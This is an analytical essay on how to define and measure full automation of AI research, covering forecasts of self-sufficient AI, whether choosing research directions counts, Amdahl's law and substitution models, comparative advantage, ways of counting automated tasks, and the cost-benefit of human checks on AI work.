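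Repair work is hard to classify, and the effects of stopping it are slow to appear. The OECD counts technicians who repair research equipment as research personnel but excludes general maintenance staff, and an AI company may use the same chips for experiments and for customers. Without technicians, the company would lose computing power only gradually. If 1% of its working chips failed each month and nobody replaced them, it would have lost 11% after a year and 30% after three. A one-year test might therefore miss most of the company's dependence on technicians.

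Fundraising and hiring are easier to exclude from AI research and development, because companies need both but neither is scientific or engineering work. At the whole-chain boundary, neither task exists, because there is nobody left to hire or borrow from.

### AI research and AI production

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra mainly distinguishes AI research from AI production, which covers everything from chips to power plants. She expects AI to master research first. Systems developed through automated research could probably learn physical skills, such as mining and semiconductor manufacturing, with far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

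In a conversation with Clara Collier for the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, discussed self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that could maintain themselves and keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, but Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

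Lee and Cotra disagree more about robots than about AI's cognitive abilities. Lee said before the conversation that AI might well have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doesn't expect enough capable robots by then. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because the AI that controls them is weak. Lee replies that robot hands are far behind human ones in touch and precision, and that the robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. He also doubts that companies will want many of them, because it is usually cheaper to buy a simpler machine that does 90% of a job and pay someone to bring it the parts.

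Lee's best evidence is the slow spread of earlier robots. When he saw Starship's delivery robots six years earlier, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. Waymo's driving software could handle 99% of cases ten years ago, but the last 1% took far longer than anyone could predict. Cotra replies that self-driving cars, too, were held back mainly by weak AI, and that AI is improving quickly.

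Their forecasts also depend on how many robots self-sufficient AI would need. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra thinks that millions would be enough, which fits her forecast. Lee has 100 million to a billion in mind, and expects manufacturers to take 10 to 20 years to make them once there is a fully capable prototype, which nobody has built yet. Durability could matter just as much. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week. If manufacturers had to scrap every robot after a week, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any one time in the tenth year of this scenario.

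Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that the demand for chips gives companies a strong reason to train AI on what those workers know, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer would be stronger if AI were already running parts of a chip factory that used to rely on such expertise. She wants someone to find out how automated factories are today at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer.

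Collier asked where the production chain ends. Chips need ores, the ores need mines and transport, and each of these needs thousands of other components. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these jobs together, so nobody would have to automate each supplier separately. That still leaves open where the chain stops. If the definition includes the whole chain, a claim that AI research is fully automated becomes a claim about most of the economy.

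The number of people that AI systems still need may be more informative about this boundary than a yes-or-no verdict. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions, and she would like researchers to track the number as it falls. She can imagine a future in which millions of robots need only thousands of people. Lee expects the number to stay much higher because the remaining jobs are scattered across so many places, such as a mine in Chile that needs someone on site.

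### Stating the boundary

Cotra and Lee could agree that AI will soon do all the software work at AI companies and still disagree by decades about when AI will need no people. Anyone who claims full automation therefore has to specify which functions must run without people, regardless of who employs those people. They also have to specify what everyone outside those functions is doing, including whether contractors still deliver data and whether chip makers deliver more chips each year, since a growing supply of chips can hide the effect of losing researchers.

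A usable claim might be that AI systems could take over all the software work at the leading company for a year and slow its progress by less than 25%, provided that chips arrived as planned and people kept doing the company's other technical work, such as repairing servers and grading data. This is true of the company in the example, whose progress would slow by 15%. If everyone else in its technical departments also had to leave, including the technicians and graders, its progress would slow by 30% and the claim would be false.

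## Does full automation include choosing what to research?

Cotra and Anthropic disagree about whether deciding what to research is part of doing the research. Suppose that AI systems did all the software work at an AI company for a year, after a person had told them which problems to work on. Cotra could accept this as full automation, since she imagines that people would still set broad goals for teams of thousands of agents. Anthropic could not, because in its account of possible futures, AI development is only "substantially automated" while people set research directions and judge results. Full recursive self-improvement is a separate scenario in that account.

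These decisions range from choices that take a minute and affect an afternoon's work to ones that commit a company for a decade. The table lists them from narrowest to broadest.

| Choice | Example | Who decides now | What it would mean for AI to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in a session | Inspect the training data or rerun a failed test | Researchers and agents together | Agents pick every step and leave dead ends without correction |
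| Next experiment | Try a new mix of mathematical texts on a small model | Mostly researchers, but agents where someone has set the problem | AI decides which experiments deserve computing power |
| Project | Find out why models fail at long proofs | Researchers and team leaders | AI starts projects and abandons them |
| Research agenda | Put mathematics ahead of biology for a year | Senior researchers and executives | AI divides the company's chips among competing projects |
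| Purpose | Build AI that benefits humanity | Founders, owners and executives | AI pursues aims that no person gave it |

People still make nearly all the broad research choices. METR examined Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026 that human researchers remain in control of it, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

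A broad choice about what to research limits the narrower choices but doesn't settle them. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers apparently chose these other uses for the chips after the company imposed the restriction.

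### Claude's next step against the researcher's

Anthropic has tested the narrowest of these choices by comparing Claude with its own researchers. It looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray before it got back on track. Various Claude models then read the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the proposal from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

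"Better" here meant better in the opinion of another Claude with hindsight. Nobody carried out the proposals, so it isn't known whether they would have ended the sessions sooner. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, and it warns that the comparison is not like for like. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude "matched the human's judgment" 51% of the time, which makes Claude sound closer to the researchers than it was.

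To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time in these cases, so it didn't simply favour Claude. The two results also allow a rough estimate for a whole session. Suppose Mythos Preview's proposal wins 64% of the time when the researcher is about to go astray and 20% of the time when she isn't. If she goes astray at one moment in five, its proposals would win about 29% of the time overall. They would win more than half the time only if she went astray at more than two-thirds of all moments, which is probably unrealistic for a working researcher.

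The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone. It amounts to about 17 more moments out of 129, a sample so small that either figure could easily be several points too high or too low by chance. The improvement is still probably real, and Anthropic reasonably calls it an early signal, since daily research consists largely of such decisions. But in each of these sessions, the problem had already been chosen before Claude proposed anything.

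### Research taste

*Research taste* is the skill of judging which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Anthropic considers it an area where people still have an advantage. The company's examples include knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

Taste matters because experiments use computing power even when they take up no human time. Suppose a company has 1,000 ideas, of which 20 would work, and enough chips to test 100. If it picked ideas at random, it would find about two of the good ones. If its researchers had good enough taste that one in ten of their picks worked, it would find ten, five times as many with the same chips. AI with poor taste could make up for it by testing more ideas, but only if it had more chips or tests that used less computing power.

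AI can already choose experiments very well when someone else has set the aim and the measure of success. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and decides what to try next. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The test requires little taste, because timing the code shows immediately whether a change has helped.

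Feedback on broader choices is slower and less certain. A bad next step might waste an afternoon, but a company may need years to discover that it chose the wrong agenda, and it never finds out how the alternatives would have gone. This probably makes taste in agendas harder to teach to AI, and certainly harder to measure. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, observes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to measure.

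Anthropic suggests that research taste may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems failed at first but later learned to do. It also acknowledges that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce such taste. The comparison seems to fit choosing the next step in a session better than choosing a research agenda, since most people can tell within seconds whether someone has explained a joke correctly.

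### From research intern to researcher

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that does clearly specified assignments for the people who direct it. Some of these assignments would take a skilled researcher several days, although OpenAI's agents still often need help with tasks of four to eight hours. People continue to set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the deadline for the intern in October 2025, along with a deadline of March 2028 for an automated researcher.

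The length of a task is a poor guide to how much choice it involves. Reproducing a published result might take a week without requiring any decisions about the problem, while deciding to abandon a project might take five minutes. Anthropic describes giving its employees more choice as they advance. At first they get specific tasks, such as fixing a broken export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. OpenAI's research intern doesn't get to make that kind of decision, even when its assignment would take a person several days.

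It is less clear who would choose the problems for OpenAI's automated researcher. The company wants it to advance deep learning (the technique behind today's leading models) and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend), and to work "under human supervision". If the supervisors chose every project, the system would be an intern that could handle longer assignments. If they only approved a list of aims once a year, it could do almost everything that researchers do now. Both systems would fit OpenAI's description. Pachocki wants people to stay involved on principle, so OpenAI might have them continue to choose projects even after its AI could choose better.

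### Is setting the aim part of the work?

A family that owns a shipping company might decide to carry grain instead of cars. If machines loaded the ships and planned the routes, most people would call the shipping fully automated even though the family still chose the cargo. By the same reasoning, people who donate money for malaria research aren't doing malaria research, and the owners of an AI company aren't doing AI research when they decide what its models should be good at.

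Another reason to leave aims out of the definition is practical. If AI also had to choose the purpose of the research, only systems that pursued their own aims would count as full automation. A company whose AI followed instructions could never qualify, even if the AI was extremely capable and the staff contributed almost nothing.

The opposing view is that choosing problems is the scarcest part of research, so a definition that omits it is empty. Anthropic raises this objection to its own evidence, noting that if choosing problems matters most, Claude is a capable assistant but couldn't drive progress by itself. Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic's employees now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, which makes choosing well among them more valuable. Poor choice of ideas was also the main thing that held back Redwood Research's agents on a hard AI research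 task. If full automation didn't include choosing problems, a company could claim it while a handful of people still determined whether its research made progress.

Anthropic replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design on which today's leading models rely, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Pachocki takes a similar view of OpenAI's history, seeing new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling. But he also recalls that around 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned and concentrated on a few research directions that could use it, because it believed it couldn't be at the frontier otherwise. That choice of agenda led to years of routine work. So even if such choices are rare, a company that couldn't make them without people would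 still depend on people for much of its progress.

Both arguments are sound, but they are about different kinds of choice. The family's decision to carry grain expresses what it wants, whereas a researcher who prefers one training method to another is predicting what will work, and an experiment can prove her wrong. A research agenda usually combines the two. OpenAI believes that it could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but Pachocki writes that the company prioritises automating AI research and alignment work because they are more urgent. Whether more attention would improve the mathematics is a technical question, but the urgency of the other work depends partly on what OpenAI values. Pachocki adds that the company spends a lot of time studying how abilities carry over to new tasks and which abilities to prioritise, and this sounds much more like research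 than ownership.

### One sentence a year

In a hypothetical AI company without researchers, AI systems do everything except set the yearly goal, which a person writes every January in a single sentence, such as "make the next model better at mathematics".

Suppose the owner, who loves mathematics, writes the sentence. The AI systems work out what "better" should mean, choose the projects, run the experiments and deliver the model in December. Without the sentence, they might have focused on biology and made just as much progress there. The AI systems have still done all of the research, even though the owner chose its direction.

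Now suppose the writer is a scientist who wants the most capable model overall. She has noticed that training on mathematics makes models better at reasoning in general, which the AI systems have overlooked. With her sentence, which takes a minute to write, they gain 10 points on a general index of capability. Without it, they would have concentrated on something easier to measure and gained 6. The company would therefore lose 40% of its progress without her, which exceeds Cotra's limit of 25%.

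The words are the same in both cases, so the sentence alone doesn't show whether its writer was doing research. A better test is to explain the company's aims to someone without technical knowledge and have that person write the sentence instead. If the company then progresses towards those aims just as quickly, writing the sentence isn't research. Anyone could pass on the owner's wish for better mathematics. But someone who knew only that the scientist wanted the most capable model would probably write "make the next model as capable as possible", and the company would be back to 6 points.

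Replacing the person who writes the instructions is also more informative than removing her. If the AI systems waited for an instruction before starting work, removing everyone would stop all progress, and the removal loss would be 100%. But the systems would need a person only to start them, since a passer-by could give the instruction, or the owner could write one that covered every future year.

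The sentence could also depend on a lot of earlier human work. If 50 researchers spent the autumn running experiments to decide between mathematics and biology, the sentence in January would be the result of a large research project, and a fair test would have to remove those researchers too. If the writer later sent back three finished models because their proofs looked unconvincing, she would also be contributing her judgement of the results, even if she never wrote a second sentence.

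### When an instruction becomes research

Adding detail to an instruction doesn't necessarily make it research. A customer could write ten pages about the kinds of proof a model should produce, how long it may take and what notation it should use, without contributing anything to the research. A short instruction like "Train on computer-checkable proofs" is a research contribution if the AI systems wouldn't have thought of it.

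In the yearly example, the owner would only be expressing a preference if they asked for better proofs even if arithmetic got worse. An instruction becomes research work when it contains information about how to succeed that the AI systems would otherwise have had to discover, or might never have discovered. What counts as research work therefore changes as AI improves. Recommending a training method could save the systems months of work one year, but the next year they might choose the same method without being told.

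Instructions about how to measure success are the hardest to classify. Anthropic says the only meaningful human role in its agents' work on weak supervisors was setting direction, which included writing the scoring rubric. The rubric reflected what people wanted to know, but it also gave the agents a score with a clear floor and ceiling, so they could tell whether each idea had helped. On many open problems, much of the research is finding such a score. The owner's sentence leaves this work to the AI systems, because "better at mathematics" could mean competition problems, original proofs or engineering calculations. The sentence is enough if the systems can choose tests that reflect what the owner cares about. But if they choose a test that a model can pass by guessing, and a person has to design a better one, that person is doing research.

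It is unclear whether a company whose AI received one sentence a year from a human could reach the top level of the automation scale that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which introduced the scale, describes the second-highest level as AI that completes most of a task from a "high-level ask" while a person supervises and approves the results. The highest level allows "little or no human involvement", which could include a sentence a year. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the highest level more strictly, as AI that also identifies the problem and determines what work it requires. Anthropic reports that Claude has not reached the highest level in any of the work it measured.

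Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes deciding what to work on and how to allocate resources. Epoch AI tried to divide tasks that require taste more finely than others, because people disagree about them. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training. Choosing an agenda could similarly be split into stating what the owners want and predicting which research will achieve it. Full automation would then require AI to make the predictions without help, but the owners could still state what they want.

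## What if AI does all but a few of the tasks?

If AI systems took over everything in AI research except one decision, such as whether to scale up a promising experiment, nearly all the work would be automated, but a company would still need a person to make that decision. A *residual task* is one that people keep after machines have taken over the rest, because AI can't yet do it acceptably.

Some tasks are likely to be left for people because AI's capabilities are *jagged*, meaning AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem about as hard. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeed much more often at monitoring training runs than at launching them.

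### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the total speed-up when only part of a process gets faster. Consider a research project that takes a year when people do everything. People keep the tasks that fill a share s of that year and do them at the usual speed. AI takes over the rest and does it k times as fast. The human tasks still take s years, and the AI tasks now take (1 − s)/k years. Dividing the original year by the new total gives:

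speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If people keep 1% of the work in a one-year project, it can never take less than 1% of a year, or about four days. As AI gets faster, the speed-up can approach 100 but not exceed it. If people keep 5% and AI does the rest 50 times as fast, the project takes 0.05 + 0.95/50 = 0.069 years, or about 25 days. The speed-up is about 14.5, and even infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 20. People are busy for 18 of the 25 days, so the staff could feel indispensable even though AI does 95% of the work they used to do.

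Anthropic imagines a cautious scenario in which people spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that consists of setting directions. By Amdahl's law, research could go at most about 11 times as fast if that fraction were 9%, and 100 times as fast if it were 1%.

Amdahl's law assumes that someone does the human tasks. If the project can't be finished without those tasks, a company whose people do the last 1% could be almost 100 times as fast as before and still have a removal loss of 100%. It would therefore be a mistake to wait for full automation before worrying about speed. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. The mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise allows people to keep a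 substantial role in a nearly closed loop of AI improving AI, provided the company can evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently.

The same arithmetic applies to the computing power needed to train a model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider training that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses one unit of computing power and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency only about doubles. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with the basic design of models. Progress could then surge for a while and stall.

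### When tasks can replace one another

Amdahl's law treats the list of tasks as fixed and every task as necessary. In practice, more of one kind of work can often make up for less of another. Economists represent this with a production function such as:

pace = (s·h^θ + (1 − s)·k^θ)^(1/θ)

Here h is the speed of the human tasks and k the speed of the AI tasks, both relative to before AI. Theta (θ) measures how easily the tasks can replace one another. When θ is −1 and people work at their usual speed (h = 1), the formula is Amdahl's law. When θ is 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes. The table uses the earlier example, in which people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest 50 times as fast. When the people leave, h falls to zero.

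| θ | Pace with people | Pace without people | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching −∞ | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 14.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 | 41.1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 0.1% |

Between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5, the pace with people rises only from 41 to 46, but the removal loss drops from 100% to 1.5%. Measuring the speed-up therefore wouldn't distinguish a company that would stop making progress without people from one that would barely slow down.

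A company can also work around a task that AI can't do well, for example by running more experiments to make up for its AI's poor research taste. Or it can drop the task. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise an experiment's main lessons. Human researchers need these memos, but AI systems might not if they have other ways of sharing what they learn. If writing memos were the last 1% of the work still done by humans, dropping them would remove the limit of 100 even if AI never learned to write a good memo.

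The faster AI gets, the more tempting it becomes to drop human tasks that are still useful. Suppose people keep 1% of the work, reviewing plans for experiments, and AI does the rest 1,000 times as fast. The company is then about 91 times as fast as it was before AI. Without the reviews, it would get through experiments about 1,010 times as fast as before AI, if it had enough computing power to run them. Even if those experiments were only half as valuable on average, the company would progress about 505 times as fast as before AI. If the reviews also protected against accidents, dropping them would add a risk that these figures don't include.

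### Benjamin Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a production function of this kind to estimate how much AI could speed up research on a fixed budget. In his model, the speedup depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how easily tasks can replace one another. In his main examples, θ is −1 and machines account for a third of the budget, roughly as in official statistics on research spending.

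In Jones's model, if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do but took over no others, research would become only 2.25 times as fast. Machines would do their third of the work instantly and at no cost, which would make research 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. The laboratory could then spend the money it saved on the human tasks, which would speed research up by another factor of 1.5. If infinitely capable AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, research could become up to 4 times as fast. If it took over 90% of them, research could become up to 225 times as fast. The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more in this model than how well it does them. Even infinitely capable AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks to make research ten times as fast.

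The figure of 225 depends on the laboratory being free to move money to the remaining human tasks. Those tasks used to take up a fifteenth of the budget, so automating everything else makes research 15 times as fast. Spending the whole budget on them then multiplies the speed by 15 again. This second gain is plausible for work that many people can share, such as grading answers. But 15 chief scientists can't choose a company's research agenda 15 times as fast as one can. If extra people couldn't speed up the remaining tasks at all, research would be at most 15 times as fast.

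In the same model, complete automation can bring a surprisingly small gain. If machines did half of the tasks and then took over the other half without getting any better on average, research would become 2.25 times as fast. If the machines had been barely worth using, research wouldn't speed up at all. So a company with no human researchers could have a smaller speed-up than one that still needed people for 1% of the work.

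Jones's best evidence for setting θ at −1 comes from a study he did earlier with Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The median estimate was about −1, but the study compared teams with different people, not different machines. He also notes that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects large gains in economic growth only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such "weak links".

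Other economists are less sure that bottlenecks will hold growth back. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues that allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks quickly enough. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines in the American economy have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people. They conclude that automation's gains come mainly from shifting tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. The value of θ for AI research is still unknown. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how well researchers and computing power for experiments can replace each other.

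### Does AI 2027 bet against Amdahl's law?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, assumes that AI will make AI research 5 times as fast once it can do all the coding, 25 times as fast once it can do the best researchers' jobs, and eventually 2,000 times as fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the scenario's forecasts, objects that such speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of the research. By Amdahl's law, a 2,000-fold speed-up would leave people with at most 0.05% of the original work, or one hour in a working year of 2,000 hours.

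The critic gives an example in the comments. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but no help with the other 10. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can become at most 100 times as fast.

The scenario's own defence is that better judgement can compensate for slow work. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. Amdahl's law would limit the gain from faster work to a factor of two, but progress could still triple if AI chose experiments that were three times as valuable. The critic replies that AI research includes many other activities, such as cleaning data and designing tests, and that a company can't compensate for all of them in this way. Choosing better experiments is also an advanced skill,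 which AI will probably acquire late.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the critic had misunderstood the milestones. By definition, a "superhuman AI researcher" can do everything that would otherwise hold research back, so no serious tasks remain. It would also work 30 times as fast as people, which would speed up even activities where it was only as good as they are. The critic accepted this, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, added that such a system could be worse than people at a few activities, but not much worse.

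The disagreement is then about how long it will take to build an AI without such gaps. Greenblatt expects AI to become able to do nearly everything at about the same time, apart from vision and physical tasks. The critic expects gaps to persist, and notes that many very fast AI systems might not be worth much if they choose experiments badly. Greenblatt acknowledges that a shortage of computing power could also keep the speed-up well below the scenario's figures. If Greenblatt is right about the definition, Amdahl's law is mainly a reason to expect the milestone later, because AI must first master the last important tasks.

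### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's figures on code show that a task can be largely automated without a comparable gain in the speed of the whole process. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

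Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate how the eightfold increase in code affects research productivity. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. In his simplest model, a researcher's output is the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. Eight times as much code then makes researchers about 2.8 times (√8) as productive.

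The result barely changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other, because researchers would also divide their time differently. His equations give these results for three cases:

| Code and other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to substitute | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Simplest model | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
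| Easy to substitute | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The first row uses the same degree of substitution as Benjamin Jones's main examples. The eightfold increase would be impossible under a strict form of Amdahl's law, in which every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If AI couldn't speed up half of the work, researchers could complete at most twice as many projects, and so would need at most twice as much code. So either extra code can partly make up for other work, or much of the new code adds little.

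Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code for a task when allowed to use AI. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But if nobody would have spent four years on those errors, fixing them wasn't worth four years of work.

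One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that half of it might have very little value. The eightfold increase would then shrink to 2.7-fold, and researchers would be only about 1.6 times as productive. Kwa still thinks the true productivity multiplier is probably above 2, and his central estimate is 2.5. He also expects it to be higher if AI helps with work other than coding.

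AI progress speeds up by less than the researchers do. Greenblatt's rough rule is to raise the researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55, so if they work 2.8 times as fast, progress is about 1.8 times as fast, and if they work 1.6 times as fast, progress is about 1.3 times as fast. So even with Claude writing most of the code, and eight times as much code being written, progress may have sped up by less than a factor of two.

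### Why people might keep tasks that AI does better

People might keep some tasks even after AI becomes better at all of them. The reason is *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that work should go to whoever gives up the least by doing it, even if someone else would do it better. This principle matters as long as AI labour is scarce, which it will be while chips are scarce.

Suppose every experiment involves two tasks, writing the code and judging the result. In an hour, a person can write the code for 1 experiment or judge 2 results. An AI system can write the code for 100 experiments or judge 4 results, so it is 100 times as fast at coding but only twice as fast at judging.

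With 1,000 hours of AI labour and no people, the company could complete about 3,850 experiments. If it also had 1,000 hours of human labour, it should have the people judge results. They could judge 2,000 experiments, and the AI could write the code for those in 20 hours. In its remaining 980 hours, the AI could complete about 3,770 more experiments alone, for a total of about 5,770. Although its AI is better at everything, the company would fail Cotra's test because losing the people would reduce output by a third.

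If the company had 10,000 hours of AI labour instead, the AI could complete about 38,460 experiments alone and 40,380 with the people's help. The removal loss would be less than 5%, so the company would pass the test, even though neither the AI nor the people had changed.

In both cases, an hour of human work adds about 1.9 experiments, half as many as an hour of AI labour. If an hour of AI labour cost $100, the company could pay people up to $50 an hour. But if cheaper chips brought the cost down to $2, it would pay them no more than $1. Comparative advantage therefore ensures that people could do something useful, but not that they would earn a living wage. The example also leaves out the time that AI systems would lose waiting for people.

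*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a paper on the limits of automation, makes a similar distinction. While computing power is limited, people may keep a task just because automating it would take too much computing power. If computing power were unlimited, they would keep work only if some essential physical task couldn't be automated at all.

Cost also matters in defining full automation. In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more per dollar than a person. An AI that was twice as productive but cost three times as much would stay unused. Cunningham and colleagues call AI research "automatable" once AI can, at equal cost, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. They stress that people might still have research jobs after that, because companies can be slow to adopt AI and regulation can require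 people.

When Anthropic describes research taste as a human comparative advantage, it mainly means that people still have better research taste than AI. That advantage would disappear if AI improved enough, whereas comparative advantage in the economic sense would remain.

### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

The share of tasks AI does depends on how someone divides up the work. If AI does nine of the ten tasks on a list, its share is 90%. If someone splits each of those nine into 11 smaller tasks, AI does 99 out of 100, or 99%, even though it does the same work as before.

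Epoch AI's list has more than 60 tasks. The institute split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. The rule is sensible, but it makes the count depend on forecasts. Epoch AI also made finer divisions among tasks that require taste, which probably lowers the automated share for now because people still do most of that work. PaperBench, a test in which AI tries to replicate 20 machine learning papers, divides the work much more finely, into 8,316 separately graded tasks.

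Weighting the tasks can change the result even more. In the earlier project, where people kept 5% of the work and AI did the rest 50 times as fast, suppose that the human part was one task out of 100 and that the people who did it earned twice the average salary. All of these figures would then be correct:

| Basis of the count | Automated share |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 99% |
| Working time before AI | 95% |
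| Payroll before AI | 90% |
| Time the project takes now | 28% |

Amdahl's law uses the working time that tasks took before AI. None of the four figures shows whether the project could continue without people, because that depends on whether the last remaining task is essential.

The weights could also reflect how well AI does each task. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic weights the tasks in each occupation by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job, and finds that this changes which occupations look most exposed to AI. But a simple average can still hide a serious weakness. An AI that succeeds every time at half of the tasks and 10% of the time at the other half averages 55%. When one mistake can ruin a project, Jones recommends an average that gives more weight to the weakest results. The harmonic mean (θ = −1) of these success rates is only 18%.

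The list of tasks also changes as AI spreads. If AI does 90 out of 100 tasks and the company then gives it 100 new ones that nobody would have done otherwise, the automated share rises to 95%, although people still do the same ten tasks. New tasks for people lower the share. Computers transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important ones, according to the economist Bronwyn Hall in a discussion that Jones cites. Jones also expects AI to create new work, especially checking what it produces, and people may have to do some of it.

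*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* avoids these shifts by fixing the list of tasks and their weights in advance, so the automated share rises only when AI takes over more of the original work. But Epoch AI warns that AI might make progress in ways that hardly resemble human research. A fixed list could then count several tasks as human work even though research no longer needed them, or omit a new task that research depended on.

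## How reliable must AI be before nobody checks its work?

Even if AI took over every other task in AI research, people might still check the results. A company has reason to stop checking once a check costs more than it saves, unless a law or company rule requires the check. How reliable the AI must be to reach that point depends on the cost of the check and the damage an error would do.

### When a check pays

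Suppose AI makes a serious error in a share e of its work. A person's check costs c and catches an error, if there is one, with probability d. Catching the error avoids a loss of L. On average the check saves e × d × L, so it pays as long as

c < e × d × L

The check stops paying when the error rate falls to c / (d × L), so

required reliability = 1 − c / (d × L)

If a check costs $200, or an hour or two of an engineer's time, and catches 80% of errors, the required reliability rises steeply with the loss:

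| What an error would cost | Reliability at which the check stops paying |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 75% |
| $50,000 | 99.5% |
| $1 million | 99.975% |
| $50 million | 99.9995% |

A company could therefore let its AI run small experiments unchecked while people still reviewed every decision to start a $50 million training run. Each review would be worth $200 until the AI made no more than one error in 200,000 such decisions.

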